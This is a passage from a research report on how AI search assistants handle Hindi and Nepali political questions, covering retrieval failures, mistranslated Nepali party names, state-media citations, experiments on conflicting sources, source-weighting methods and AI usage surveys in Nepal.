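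Suzgun and colleagues also switched search off, and accuracy in English fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51 and 61 per cent. Guessing would have scored 20 per cent. In Hindi, search added only about 15 points to GPT-5's score, half of what it added in English. Without search, GPT-5 therefore scored about 60 per cent in Hindi and 58 per cent in English. The questions differed between the two languages, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-5 understood Hindi well enough and that its searches worked badly.

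Most of the wrong answers seem to have come from failing to find the right page. Three language models sorted all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39 per cent of cases, the assistant had found no useful page, and in another 33 per cent it had found a page on the right topic but with different details. It had misread the right page in only 3 per cent. All three models agreed on just over half the cases, so the exact shares are uncertain.

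These results differ from those of the Sri Lankan audit, where Sinhala did not trail English, probably because the questions were different. Most of the Sri Lankan questions were about how elections work, and a single well-known page can answer such a question in any language. The BBC questions depended on details that might appear in only a few local reports. A Nepali voter who asks how many seats the House of Representatives has is asking the Sri Lankan kind of question, while one who asks what a candidate promised at a rally yesterday is asking the BBC kind.

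### How a Hindi question ends at an English page

One Hindi question was what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave the figure as 7 per cent, but GPT-5 answered 10 per cent.

Suzgun and colleagues explain such errors as a series of steps, each of which can look reasonable:

1. The assistant understands the Hindi question and sends a query to a search engine, possibly in English.
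2. The search engine ranks English pages about Indian seafarers above the Hindi article.
3. The English pages give a figure of 10 to 12 per cent, which may refer to another year or a differently defined group.
4. The assistant reads that figure correctly and chooses the matching option.
5. It writes the answer in Hindi, often with a link.

The user gets a fluent Hindi sentence that agrees with its source, and has no sign that a Hindi article gave a different number. Companies don't disclose enough about their search systems to show which step causes the switch to English. The assistant may write English queries, the search engine may rank English pages higher, or there may be more English pages on the subject. The researchers also ran all their searches from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would get.

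GPT-5 linked to Sagar Sandesh, an Indian maritime news site, so an English source isn't necessarily foreign. It also isn't clear that the answer of 10 per cent was wrong. The study counted it as an error because it differed from the article, but the question didn't ask for the BBC's figure.

Across all the Hindi questions, the assistants cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. It received 3.1 per cent of the citations, ahead of Hindustan Times (2.5), Aaj Tak (2.2) and India Today (2.1), of which only Aaj Tak publishes mainly in Hindi. These shares are small because the citations were spread over a great many sites. The ranking doesn't show that English pages outnumbered Hindi ones overall, because Wikipedia is one large site while Hindi journalism is divided among many. The sources used by the two Gemini models, which were the most accurate in Hindi, are hard to count because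 their links are redirect addresses that hide the destination.

Heavy use of English sources can't fully explain the Hindi results. Accuracy in Russian was 90 per cent, even though English Wikipedia and The Guardian together received 5.4 per cent of citations on the Russian questions, against 2.2 per cent for RBC, the most-cited Russian outlet. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that search engines index pages in Devanagari less well and have trouble matching the different spellings of Indian names. Both problems would also affect Nepali.

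A link is also a weak sign that an answer is right, since it shows only that the assistant found something. GPT-5 gave links in 98 per cent of its replies and was right 85 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro gave them in 85 per cent and was right 94 per cent of the time. However, the American audit by de la Fuente and colleagues found that answers without links were more likely to be wrong.

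### Questions that contain a mistake

People often get a detail wrong when they ask about the news. To test how assistants respond to such errors, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 English questions. One question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. His father, the civil rights leader, was the one who had died. GPT-5 gave the son's name and linked to his Wikipedia article, but did not mention that he was alive.

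The four assistants tested scored between 88 and 96 per cent on the original questions. When the questions were altered, Grok 4 scored 70 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 55, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46 and GPT-5 19, barely above the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

The scores depend on more than scepticism. Gemini noticed the mistake in 80 per cent of the questions, Claude in 78, Grok in 59 and GPT-5 in 36. Claude often pointed out the mistake but then chose a wrong option. In an ordinary conversation, the warning would still have helped the user. Grok scored higher than its rate of noticing mistakes. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to its search, which often found the right facts. But assistants got credit for choosing an option such as "Insufficient information to answer", so Grok may have earned some points by failing to find an answer.

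Assistants did far better with the misleading claims in the American audit, but those claims were mostly familiar, and fact-checkers won't yet have covered a small mistake in yesterday's news. Someone who had read only the headline about Nepal's Press Council ordinance might ask when the president signed it. To answer correctly, an assistant would have to question whether the president had signed it instead of looking for a date. No published test shows how often assistants do this in Nepali or Hindi.

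### Crawler blocks and licences

Some pages are unavailable to an assistant however well it searches. Most news sites have a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated programs called crawlers may fetch. A publisher can use it to allow Google's search crawler but ask an AI company's crawler to stay out. The file is only a request, and companies differ in how closely they follow it. Publishers can also threaten to sue AI companies or sell them licences to use their articles.

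The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against the AI search company Perplexity. This probably explains much of the difference in how often the assistants cited it. Although every question came from a BBC article, Grok cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its replies, GPT-5 in 0.2 per cent, and Claude and GPT-4o mini in none. Suzgun and colleagues caution that Grok's higher rate may reflect a looser approach to crawling, not a better search system. They also cite an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, which found no BBC content in ChatGPT's answers about UK news. They attribute that absence to licensing agreements, not to the quality of the BBC's journalism.

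An assistant blocked from a news site can still give the facts if other outlets have reported them, but the user then gets the story from those outlets. Claude was right 90 per cent of the time without citing the BBC once. An assistant that could not open Kantipur would find dozens of other accounts of a major event in Kathmandu, many of them agency copy or rewrites. But a story that only one newspaper had investigated might not reach the user at all.

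Blocking AI crawlers could also make the mix of sources more partisan. Commercial publishers have a reason to block crawlers, because they lose readers and advertising when an assistant answers in their place. Political parties and government news agencies want their message to spread, so they have little reason to do the same. If Nepal's independent outlets blocked crawlers and party-aligned outlets did not, a larger share of the material assistants find would be partisan, even if their search systems stayed the same. No known study has tested this, in Nepal or elsewhere.

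Evidence about whether AI assistants can access Nepali outlets is only indirect. A Nepali-language politics page that Ekantipur published in June 2026 has a tag that allows search engines to list it and follow its links. An Online Khabar page from August has a tag that allows large image previews in search results, which suggests that the outlet wants to appear there. These tags apply to search engines in general, and either outlet could still block a particular AI crawler in robots.txt. No published study appears to examine which Nepali outlets block AI crawlers, which have licensing agreements, or which ones assistants cite.

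### State-controlled media

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published the largest count of state-controlled sources, *Introducing NewsBench*, in May 2026. It covers 12,542 replies by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to questions about politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other subjects. About 15 per cent of the replies cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet. On foreign policy the share was 35 per cent overall, 51 per cent for ChatGPT and 44 per cent for Grok. Russian outlets and Chinese ones such as Xinhua and Global Times appeared often, and Iranian ones less often.

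Citing state media is sometimes appropriate. An answer about Beijing's position on a border dispute should probably link to an official Chinese source. But assistants have also cited state media when better sources were plentiful. Claude cited Global Times when asked what form of government the United States has, and ChatGPT cited the Russian outlet RT when asked why the American left criticises Donald Trump.

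Good sources did not guarantee accurate answers. Claude had the best average score for source quality, yet 41 per cent of its replies contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT cited state outlets on foreign policy more than the others did, but made errors in only 9 per cent of its replies. The replies were graded by AI judges, which agreed with Forum AI's panel of experts 86 per cent of the time. Forum AI reported a 90 per cent failure rate on American elections, but it counted any reply with a factual error, a partisan lean or a poor source as a failure. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Grok made factual errors in nearly 52 per cent of its election answers, well above the average for the four chatbots.

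Ordinary search engines have the same weakness. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports on a test with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In most cases, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. The chatbots also failed less often than the search engines, but the test judged them by different standards. A chatbot failed if it repeated a false story or left a false premise unchallenged, while a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page gave false information.

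Neither study shows how often assistants cite state media on Nepali politics. The share could be higher than in the United States because Nepal's state outlets produce much of the news. Forum AI's measure would probably miss these citations because it counts only foreign state media, and the national news agency is domestic for a Nepali user. It would also miss the agency's reports on private websites.

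### What carries over from Hindi to Nepali

The Hindi result is the best available guide to how retrieval might fail in Nepali, but it is not an estimate of accuracy there. Nepali has far fewer web pages than Hindi, so assistants could well rely on English sources even more. A search for a Nepali phrase may also return Hindi pages, since the two languages share many words. An assistant might then cite an Indian report on a Nepali election instead of a local one.

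English pages about Nepal often come from Nepali news outlets. An English search on national politics leads to The Kathmandu Post and the English editions of other Nepali outlets, whose reporters are in Kathmandu. Switching to English may therefore do little harm for a question about who leads the government, and it could help if the Nepali pages are out of date. It would do more harm for a question about a ward or a provincial candidate, because the English-language press covers them less.

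The larger difference is the kind of source. The BBC is well indexed, follows common standards across its services and is not tied to a party. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, an assistant that found the BBC article could treat it as correct. In Nepal, an assistant might find the right local article, report it faithfully and still pass on one party's version of events. Better retrieval would not solve that problem. Researchers study it in experiments where they choose the documents themselves.

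### A Nepali party with an Indian name

An assistant can read Nepali journalism faithfully and still get facts wrong if it reads an English translation. Baral and Mahara (2026), in *Are the MPs who are asking AI to build the country right*, reported for Kantipur on members of parliament who use ChatGPT to prepare speeches. In the English version, the line below the headline introduces Bipin Acharya as joint general secretary of the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist organisation in India with close ties to India's ruling party. Acharya is actually an official of the Rastriya Swatantra Party (RSP), which governs Nepal.

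Google's translation software produced the English page, and other pages in Nepali confirm that Acharya's party is the RSP. Ekantipur called him a member of parliament for रास्वपा (*rāswapā*), the party's usual Nepali abbreviation. Online Khabar gave the full name, राष्ट्रिय स्वतन्त्र पार्टी, followed by the same abbreviation, which combines the first syllables of the three words. The Indian organisation's name also begins with *rā* and *swa* and is far more common in text from the region, which is probably why the software used it.

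The same mistake appeared on Ekantipur's English pages for about six months. In December 2025, its article *RSVP-Balen agreement* (2025) described the pact that brought Balendra Shah into the RSP as an agreement with the RSS, a Hindu nationalist group. The article reported a rival party's complaint that the pact did not mention secularism or federalism. Because a deal with Hindu nationalists could easily have left out secularism, readers would have had no reason in the story to suspect the mistake.

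That article's headline has another mistranslation, "RSVP", which also appears in Ekantipur's *Balendra Shah is a senior leader of RSVP* (2026). The web address of Online Khabar's article about Acharya also contains "rsvp", so the problem with the abbreviation isn't limited to one newspaper.

Some of the errors concerned the election directly. *Munilal joined JSP Nepal from Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS) in two days* (Ram, 2026), published five weeks before the vote, covered politicians changing parties in Saptari, a district in Madhesh. According to the English version, one of them had filed to run for parliament as an RSS candidate. In a June report on the RSP's national convention, Ekantipur (2026) called the prime minister a senior leader of the RSS, at the head of an "RSS-led government". Khabarhub's *Leaders of Shram Sanskriti Party absent from RSP general convention* (2026), about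 the same event, correctly names the party as the RSP.

Ekantipur's *RSP calls central committee meeting to discuss elections* (17 January 2026) contains an error even more harmful to voters. The English text gives the election date as 21 March, 16 days after the actual vote on 5 March, which was 21 Falgun in the Nepali calendar. The software seems to have kept the day and replaced the month with a Western one.

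An assistant could pick up these errors without making any mistake of its own. An English question might lead it to the translated page, and so might a Nepali question that it turns into an English query. The pages carry a notice that Google does not guarantee the translation, but a system that extracts only a few sentences would probably leave out the notice. People use these pages as sources too. A paper on Shah's government from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026) links to one of Ekantipur's English pages, though on a different subject.

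There is no published evidence that an assistant has repeated the wrong party name. A capable model might well catch the error, since many of the pages contradict themselves. The headline of Ekantipur's *Bhupdev Shah becomes General Secretary of Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS)* (2026) names the Indian organisation, but the line below it has RSP. In Ekantipur's *RSP decides to make Balendra Shah the leader of the parliamentary party* (2026), the error is in the line below the headline instead. A model could also compare the page with other reports, but it would need to be careful with the initials because Nepal's national news agency, Rastriya Samachar Samiti, also goes by RSS.

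The simplest check is to open the Nepali version. On Ekantipur, its web address can differ from the English page's only by the letters "en".

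## Experiments with conflicting sources, and how to weight party-aligned outlets

An assistant that searches for a political story will often find pages that contradict each other. It may pick one version, report both or decline to answer. Source weighting is any rule or learned tendency that makes an assistant rely more on some retrieved sources than on others. Source weighting is hard to study in live assistants because outsiders rarely see everything a search returned. Researchers therefore choose or write the documents themselves, give them to a model, and change one feature at a time. Only one of the experiments described here includes Nepali, and none uses news from Nepal's party-aligned outlets.

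### What persuades a model

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) used disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and took paragraphs for each side from Google results. A model saw one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and had to choose an answer. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model chose the answer it supported.

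Paragraphs that closely matched the question won more often. Adding a sentence at the top saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, though it added no evidence. Adding scientific references or rewriting a paragraph in a neutral tone made no difference or lowered the win rate.

The five models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old. The researchers also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models' answers could not reflect an outlet's reputation. If newer models behave the same way, a party site that puts a voter's likely question in its headline could influence an answer more than a careful report worded differently.

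### Source labels and repetition

Newer experiments add the missing labels. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of short tables about invented people, buildings and events. The tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose the answer in table A, first without sources and then with them:

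source effect = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

If the probability rises from 50 to 60 per cent when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, the effect is 10 percentage points in the agency's favour. The agencies, newspapers and users were invented too, so the models could not have learned anything about them in training.

Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. This ranking makes sense where official records are reliable and the press is independent. In Nepal, however, a source labelled as government could be a civil registry or the state news service, and the news service is unreliable on disputes between the government and its critics.

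Repeating the weaker source reversed the ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice against one government table, all 13 models favoured the user's version, and the source effect moved by an average of 30 points. Showing identical tables from two different users moved it by 34 points. But when a single table named both users, the effect moved by only 6 points and the models still favoured the government. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of users behind it.

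This is a serious weakness for Nepali news, where a dozen sites may carry the same agency story. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79 per cent in one comparison and kept 72.5 per cent of the original preference. The training preserves a model's existing ranking of sources, even if that ranking is poor.

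Eight of the 13 models also assigned an average probability below 10 per cent to the option "Can't be answered" when neither table had a source to help show which was right. The experiment was in English. It allowed no step-by-step reasoning, so a leading assistant that reasons before it answers might do better.

The names of real outlets also affect which sources models choose. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, an American site that sets left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reports side by side. Each model had to choose one of three articles, sometimes with the outlets' names and sometimes without. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets when they could see the names. When the researchers swapped the names, models chose right-leaning articles more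 often if they carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Instructing the models not to be biased had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

The models did not assess reputation consistently. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80 per cent of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53 per cent when given the account name @apfactcheck. Some models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the text gave its founding year or its age in years. Nepali outlets have names in two scripts and several spellings, so models could also judge the same outlet differently depending on which form of its name appears. No published experiment appears to have tested whether models can identify which party a Nepali outlet favours, or whether this affects their answers.

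Asking a model which outlets it trusts is not a good substitute for such a test. Schuster and colleagues compared the models' stated judgements with their choices between conflicting tables, and found that the two pointed significantly in opposite directions in 38 of 195 comparisons. Khan and colleagues also found that the match between stated and actual preferences varied widely.

### English or the language of the question

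In the citation studies, assistants often cited English pages when asked questions in Hindi. The search may have found no suitable Hindi page, or the model may have had one and relied on the English page anyway. Experiments that control which documents the model receives can distinguish these explanations.

Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024), in *Faux Polyglot*, invented a festival and a war and wrote conflicting accounts of both in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, with the same amount of material in each language. Of the ten highest-ranked documents, 68 per cent were in the language of the question. The researchers then gave models two conflicting documents, one in the language of the question and one in another language. The models answered from the document in the question's language in 42 per cent of cases, from the other document in 30 per cent, and from both in only 8.55 per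 cent. When neither document was in the language of the question, the models used English documents most often and Hindi and Arabic ones least.

Search programs can appear to prefer English when most of the relevant pages are in English. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, examined a standard set of questions for which most of the passages containing answers were in English Wikipedia. Translating Korean questions into English raised the share of correct passages among the first 50 results from 16 to 25 per cent. Correcting statistically for where the answers were removed most of the apparent preference for English. Park and colleagues conclude that search programs basically favour documents in the language of the question. Their table only partly supports this, because the question's language ranks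 first for four of the eight languages.

A model can also struggle to use a source that its search found. *Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six open-weight models could cite the document that supported a given statement. The questions were in English, and the researchers changed only the language of that document. The models identified it less often in every other language than in English, with average drops of 8 points for Spanish, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. They also sometimes cited an irrelevant English document instead of a relevant one in another language. Ki and colleagues call this a language preference, but part of the effect may be that the models read Bengali and Swahili less well. Either way, someone who asks about Nepal in English may get an answer that neglects Nepali sources.

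The newest experiment, *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests stronger models. The researchers collected facts recently added to Wikipedia articles in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali but missing from the English articles. They gave a model each article with its English counterpart, either unchanged or with a conflicting version of the fact, such as a different date, inserted into the English text. They asked each question in both articles' languages. All the facts were newer than the model's training data, and the researchers dropped any question it could already answer from memory.

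When the English article lacked the fact, the commercial models usually found it in the other article, whichever language the question was in. The three small open models did so less reliably, with gaps of 12 to 18 points between the languages. When the articles conflicted, all eight models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. On average, they gave the original fact 55.7 points more often when the question was in the language of the article that contained it.

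The result was similar when the researchers put the original fact in the English article and the conflicting one in the other-language article. GPT-5.5 gave the English article's version in 76.5 per cent of its answers to English questions, but in 20.4 per cent of its answers to the same questions in the other language. Nothing in the articles showed which version was true, so a good answer would have mentioned both.

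Two people in Kathmandu could therefore get opposite accounts of a dispute because one asked in Nepali and the other in English, even if the assistant found the same pages for both. Additional training nearly removed the effect in the small models, but the researchers had to specify the correct answer in advance, which nobody can do for a new political dispute.

BordIRlines, a set of questions in 49 languages about 251 disputed territories, includes Nepali. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, paired the questions with Wikipedia passages, but had only 45 passages in Nepali, from six articles. Nepali questions mostly retrieved passages in other languages, while Armenian and Lao questions retrieved only passages in their own. A search program may favour Nepali passages and still return English ones because there are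 so few in Nepali.

Giving the models passages in several languages generally made their answers more consistent. Command-R's answers agreed across languages 64 per cent of the time without retrieval, 74 per cent with passages in the question's language, and 79 per cent with passages in English and the languages of all the countries claiming the territory. GPT-4o became slightly less consistent when it saw only passages in the question's language. It also drew different answers from the same neutral English passage about the Spratly Islands, naming Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese and China when asked in Chinese.

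Retrieving pages in more languages would help less with Nepal's party disputes than with territorial disputes, where the opposing sides often write in different languages. Nepal's rival parties all publish in Nepali, so a search could cover five languages and still miss one of the parties. Wikipedia also has neutrality rules that party-aligned outlets do not follow.

### The arithmetic of dependent sources

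Copies should count for less than separate reports, and probability theory shows by how much. Odds of 2 to 1 mean that a claim is twice as likely to be true as false. Bayes' rule updates the odds when reports appear:

new odds = old odds × P(reports | claim true) / P(reports | claim false)

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and an outlet is twice as likely to publish it if it is true as if it is false. One report then raises the odds that the claim is true to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. Reports from six such outlets raise the odds to 64 to 1, but only if each outlet investigated separately.

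| What the six reports are | New odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent reports | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Three copies of one report from each of two camps that investigated separately | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Six copies of one party's story | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Six copies of a story the party would have spread even if it were false | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The factor of two is an assumption. Nobody appears to have measured it for Nepali outlets, and it would vary with the subject. For example, a party's website may be reliable for the time of a rally but useless for explaining why the coalition broke up.

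Copying is also a matter of degree, because some editors check a story before republishing it. Suppose five editors see the first outlet's story, and each would republish it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent if it were false. Each republication then multiplies the odds that the story is true by 1.5, so if all five republish it, the odds rise from 2 to 1 to about 15 to 1, or 94 per cent. This calculation assumes that the editors check independently. If all five phone the same party official, their reports add much less.

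Identical wording or a news agency's credit line can reveal that one report was copied from another. A shared source is harder to detect when a party official briefs six reporters, because each will write a different article. Nepal's opaque media ownership hides other connections between outlets. An assistant that looked only for duplicate text would still count many dependent reports as independent.

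### Five ways to weight sources

**Reputation lists** score each outlet, and the assistant ignores low-scoring outlets or ranks them lower. The method is fast and easy to inspect. Wan and colleagues mention limiting retrieval to trustworthy sites as one possible remedy for models' poor judgement, but note that people disagree about which sites are credible and may not want a model to decide for them.

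Nepal appears to have no neutral public rating of its outlets, and it is hard to see who could produce one that all sides would accept. Neither the state's Press Council nor the party-linked journalists' associations would be neutral. A foreign rating company might cover only the larger outlets and leave out local ones in Madhesh or Karnali. A single score per outlet would also hide differences between topics, since a site can report floods accurately and coalition talks unfairly.

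**Agreement between outlets** is the simplest rule when no ratings exist: the assistant accepts the version that most sources report. If the sources are independent and right more often than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as their number grows. But when most outlets are party-aligned, the rule favours the party with the most websites. The assistant could instead count each camp once, but it would need an up-to-date list of the outlets in each camp.

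**Joint estimation**, which computer scientists often call truth discovery, estimates the outlets' reliability and the truth of their claims at the same time. The algorithm first gives all outlets equal weight and takes the majority version of each claim as true. It then scores the outlets by how often they agreed with those versions, recounts the votes with the scores as weights, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. No one has to rate the outlets in advance. When most outlets are independent, the algorithm can identify a careless one because that outlet's mistakes differ from everyone else's.

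Party-aligned outlets tend to make the same mistakes, so the method can rate the largest group as reliable just because its members agree. Some versions look for copying by checking whether sources share unusual errors. This check requires some estimate of which claims are errors, which is uncertain in a partisan dispute.

A **preference for official documents** ranks laws, election results and signed agreements above news reports. It is the best rule for voting procedures, because the electoral authority's current instructions settle most questions, but it is less suitable for disputes about the authorities' own conduct. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026), a study of political questions in the United States and Japan, favours more use of primary sources for questions with definite answers. It also cites research suggesting that such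 sources may present only what reflects well on them, and recommends adding secondary sources when a primary source is in doubt. In Nepal, an assistant should treat a ministry's press release as decisive on what the ministry announced, but not on whether the policy worked.

With **attribution**, the assistant states who reports each version and what evidence they give, without choosing between them. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026), which tests models on conflicting Chinese and English documents, also treats preserving disagreement as better than silently picking one answer. Attribution doesn't require a score for each outlet, but it does require accurate descriptions. Calling a site "pro-Congress" based on an old ownership record would introduce a new error. Long lists of competing statements can also fail to inform a voter, especially when one of the statements is easy to disprove.

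### A disputed coalition deal

In a hypothetical case from one of Nepal's provinces, two rival parties, A and B, form a coalition, and B's leader becomes chief minister. Six news sites close to A report that he promised to hand over the post to A after 18 months. One got the story from an unnamed negotiator for A, and the other five copied it. Two sites close to B deny that he made this promise. One quotes B's spokesperson, and the other copied the denial. All eight sites report that A will get the finance ministry. The agreement that both parties signed and published confirms this but does not mention a handover.

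A voter asks an assistant whether B's leader agreed to hand over the post. The methods give different answers:

| Method | Answer to the voter |
|---|---|
| Reputation list | Depends on which sites are on the list; no answer if none is |
| Agreement, counting every site | Yes, by six to two |
| Agreement, counting each camp once | Unresolved, one to one |
| Joint estimation | Yes, with more confidence than the simple count |
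| Official documents | The published agreement contains no such promise |
| Attribution | A's side says yes, citing an unnamed negotiator; B's spokesperson denies it; the published agreement does not mention it |

If the odds start even and each report or denial changes them by a factor of two, a system that counts every site doubles them six times for the six reports and halves them twice for the two denials. That puts the odds at 16 to 1 in favour of the promise, or 94 per cent. A system that ignores copies counts one report and one denial, so the odds stay even.

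Joint estimation makes the mistake worse. Suppose the algorithm examines ten claims about the talks, and the two camps agree on six and disagree on four. A's version wins each disputed claim by six votes to two, so the algorithm scores A's sites as right on all ten claims and B's as right on only six. With these scores as weights, A's six sites have a combined vote of 6.0 and B's two have 1.2, which increases A's lead from 3:1 to 5:1. If B's supporters launched five more sites that copied the denial, B would have seven sites to A's six. The algorithm would then reverse all four verdicts and rate A's sites as unreliable, even though the facts about the deal were the same.

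The document-based answer is accurate but easy to misread. Party leaders can make promises that they leave out of a published agreement, so the missing clause doesn't prove that B's leader promised nothing. An assistant that shortened the answer to "no" would be taking B's side without good evidence.

An answer that attributes each version to its source is the most useful here, especially if it makes clear that all six reports go back to one unnamed negotiator. The experiments suggest that by default a model might well follow one version instead, such as the one that appears most often, the one closest to the wording of the question, or the one in the voter's language.

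### Equal space and false balance

One objection to reporting each camp's version is that it creates false balance, because equal space can make a baseless claim look as credible as a well-supported one. If a losing party's website claimed without evidence that the RSP had won only 120 seats in March 2026, not 182, an answer that gave each number equal space would mislead the voter. It would also reward parties for disputing facts, because any denial would get them half the answer.

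The objection is right about equal space, but comparing rival camps also shows what they agree on. Parties have reasons to deny facts that hurt them. Suppose the sites close to a party would publish a damaging claim about it 30 per cent of the time if it were true and 3 per cent if it were false. Their report then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by ten. If the rival's sites have also investigated and published the claim, that multiplies the odds by the usual two, so even odds become 20 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent. Six copies from the rival's sites alone would raise the probability only to 67 per cent.

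Outlets aligned with rival parties can still make the same error, because both may have copied the same news agency or may share an interest in the claim. The Congress and the UML, for example, are rivals, but they are also former coalition partners, and both lost to the RSP. A damaging story about the RSP in outlets close to those two parties is therefore weaker evidence than the same story in an outlet close to the RSP. Coalition partners may also agree to hide a deal that embarrasses them both.

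An assistant can use the comparison without giving each side equal space. In the coalition example, it could first say that A gets the finance ministry, because the signed agreement and both camps confirm it. It could then explain the dispute over the chief minister's post, including the thin evidence on each side. It should give the official result for the number of seats won in March, and mention the losing party's claim only if the voter asks about it or there is evidence to assess.

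## Surveys, persuasion experiments and reported cases: what is known about election risk

An assistant's answers harm an election only if several things happen. Voters have to ask it about politics, get an answer that is wrong or slanted on something that matters, and believe that answer. Enough of them then have to vote differently, stay at home or lose confidence in the result.

The audits measured how often answers are wrong, from 12 per cent of English replies in an American test in 2026 to 46 per cent of all replies in Ghana in 2024. Evidence on how assistants affect people's beliefs comes mostly from Britain and the United States, and there is almost no evidence on how they affect votes. Estimates exist of how many people in Nepal use assistants, but apparently not of how many ask them about politics.

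### How many people use assistants, and for what

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. The table shows the estimates for South Asian countries and two others where researchers have audited assistants.

| Country | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% |
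| Nepal | 12.3% | 14.2% |
| Pakistan | 9.7% | 11.4% |
| Bangladesh | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Sri Lanka | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| Senegal | 12.4% | 13.9% |
| Ghana | 8.7% | 10.1% |
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% |

These are rough estimates. Microsoft starts from its own usage data, then adjusts for how many people have desktop computers and how much more they use phones, according to its *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025). Most Nepalis go online by phone, so Nepal's figure depends heavily on the phone adjustment. Ghana's figures are identical to those of 11 other West African countries, which suggests a regional estimate.

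Microsoft's estimates count any use of AI, whether it is a question about a candidate or help with homework. Baral (2026), in *13 percent of working-age Nepalis use 'Gen-AI'*, reported on the previous estimate and described use in countries like Nepal as mostly personal, by employees, students and others. The Kathmandu Post's *From induction cookers to bank records, Nepalis find ways to use AI* (2026) describes a municipal official who photographed her new induction cooker and had ChatGPT explain the buttons, which she would normally have asked her husband, son or brother-in-law to do. It also describes a ride-hailing driver who makes videos and a bank employee who checks data. None of these uses is political, but people who ask an assistant for everyday help instead of a relative may well also ask it about a ballot paper.

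Most Nepalis still get information online from sources other than AI assistants. BBC Media Action's *Understanding Mis- and Disinformation in Nepal* (2025) found that seven in ten use the internet daily, but only 40 per cent use it for anything beyond social media, such as search or email. According to Nepali Times' *What do Nepalis think of the media*, a third of respondents to the Nepal Media Survey 2024 said they read news on a phone or computer.

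International surveys show that few people rely on assistants for news, though the number is growing. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, and 1 per cent called them their main source. Weekly use was 17 per cent in the youngest age group and 5 per cent in the oldest. Nepal does not appear to be among the countries surveyed.

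Figures on AI use for news may miss some election questions, because a voter who asks how to register may not think of that as news. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that 24 per cent of people in six countries, none of them in South Asia, used AI weekly to look for information and 6 per cent used it for news.

The most direct figure on elections comes from a survey of 2,499 people in Britain for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). In the week before the 2024 general election, up to 32 per cent of chatbot users, or 13 per cent of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. If Nepali users behaved the same way, between 4 and 5 per cent of working-age Nepalis would have done so before the March 2026 election. But British users may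 be a poor guide, since many Nepalis have taken up assistants for study or office work.

### ChatGPT in Nepal's parliament

Members of parliament are the best-documented political users of AI assistants in Nepal. Baral and Mahara describe several cases from May 2026. The most controversial involved the Deputy Speaker, Rubi Kumari Thakur of the Shram Sanskriti Party, a small party outside the government.

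The Constitutional Council, which nominates the chief justice, had recommended Manoj Kumar Sharma. Prime Minister Shah, who chairs the council, had proposed him, and Thakur had gone along by staying silent. She answered her critics by posting text in Nepali and Maithili that ChatGPT had prepared. She also posted a screenshot of a sentence describing another judge, Sapna Pradhan Malla, as "considered close to UML". She deleted the post after heavy criticism.

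It is unclear from the sentence who considers the judge close to the party. The claim could reflect a rival party's accusation, a newspaper's judgement or the wording of Thakur's own question. Baral and Mahara do not report what she asked or whether ChatGPT gave a source, and they neither confirm nor refute the claim. The case is therefore evidence that a senior official used an unattributed sentence from an assistant in a dispute over the country's highest judicial post, but not that ChatGPT made an error.

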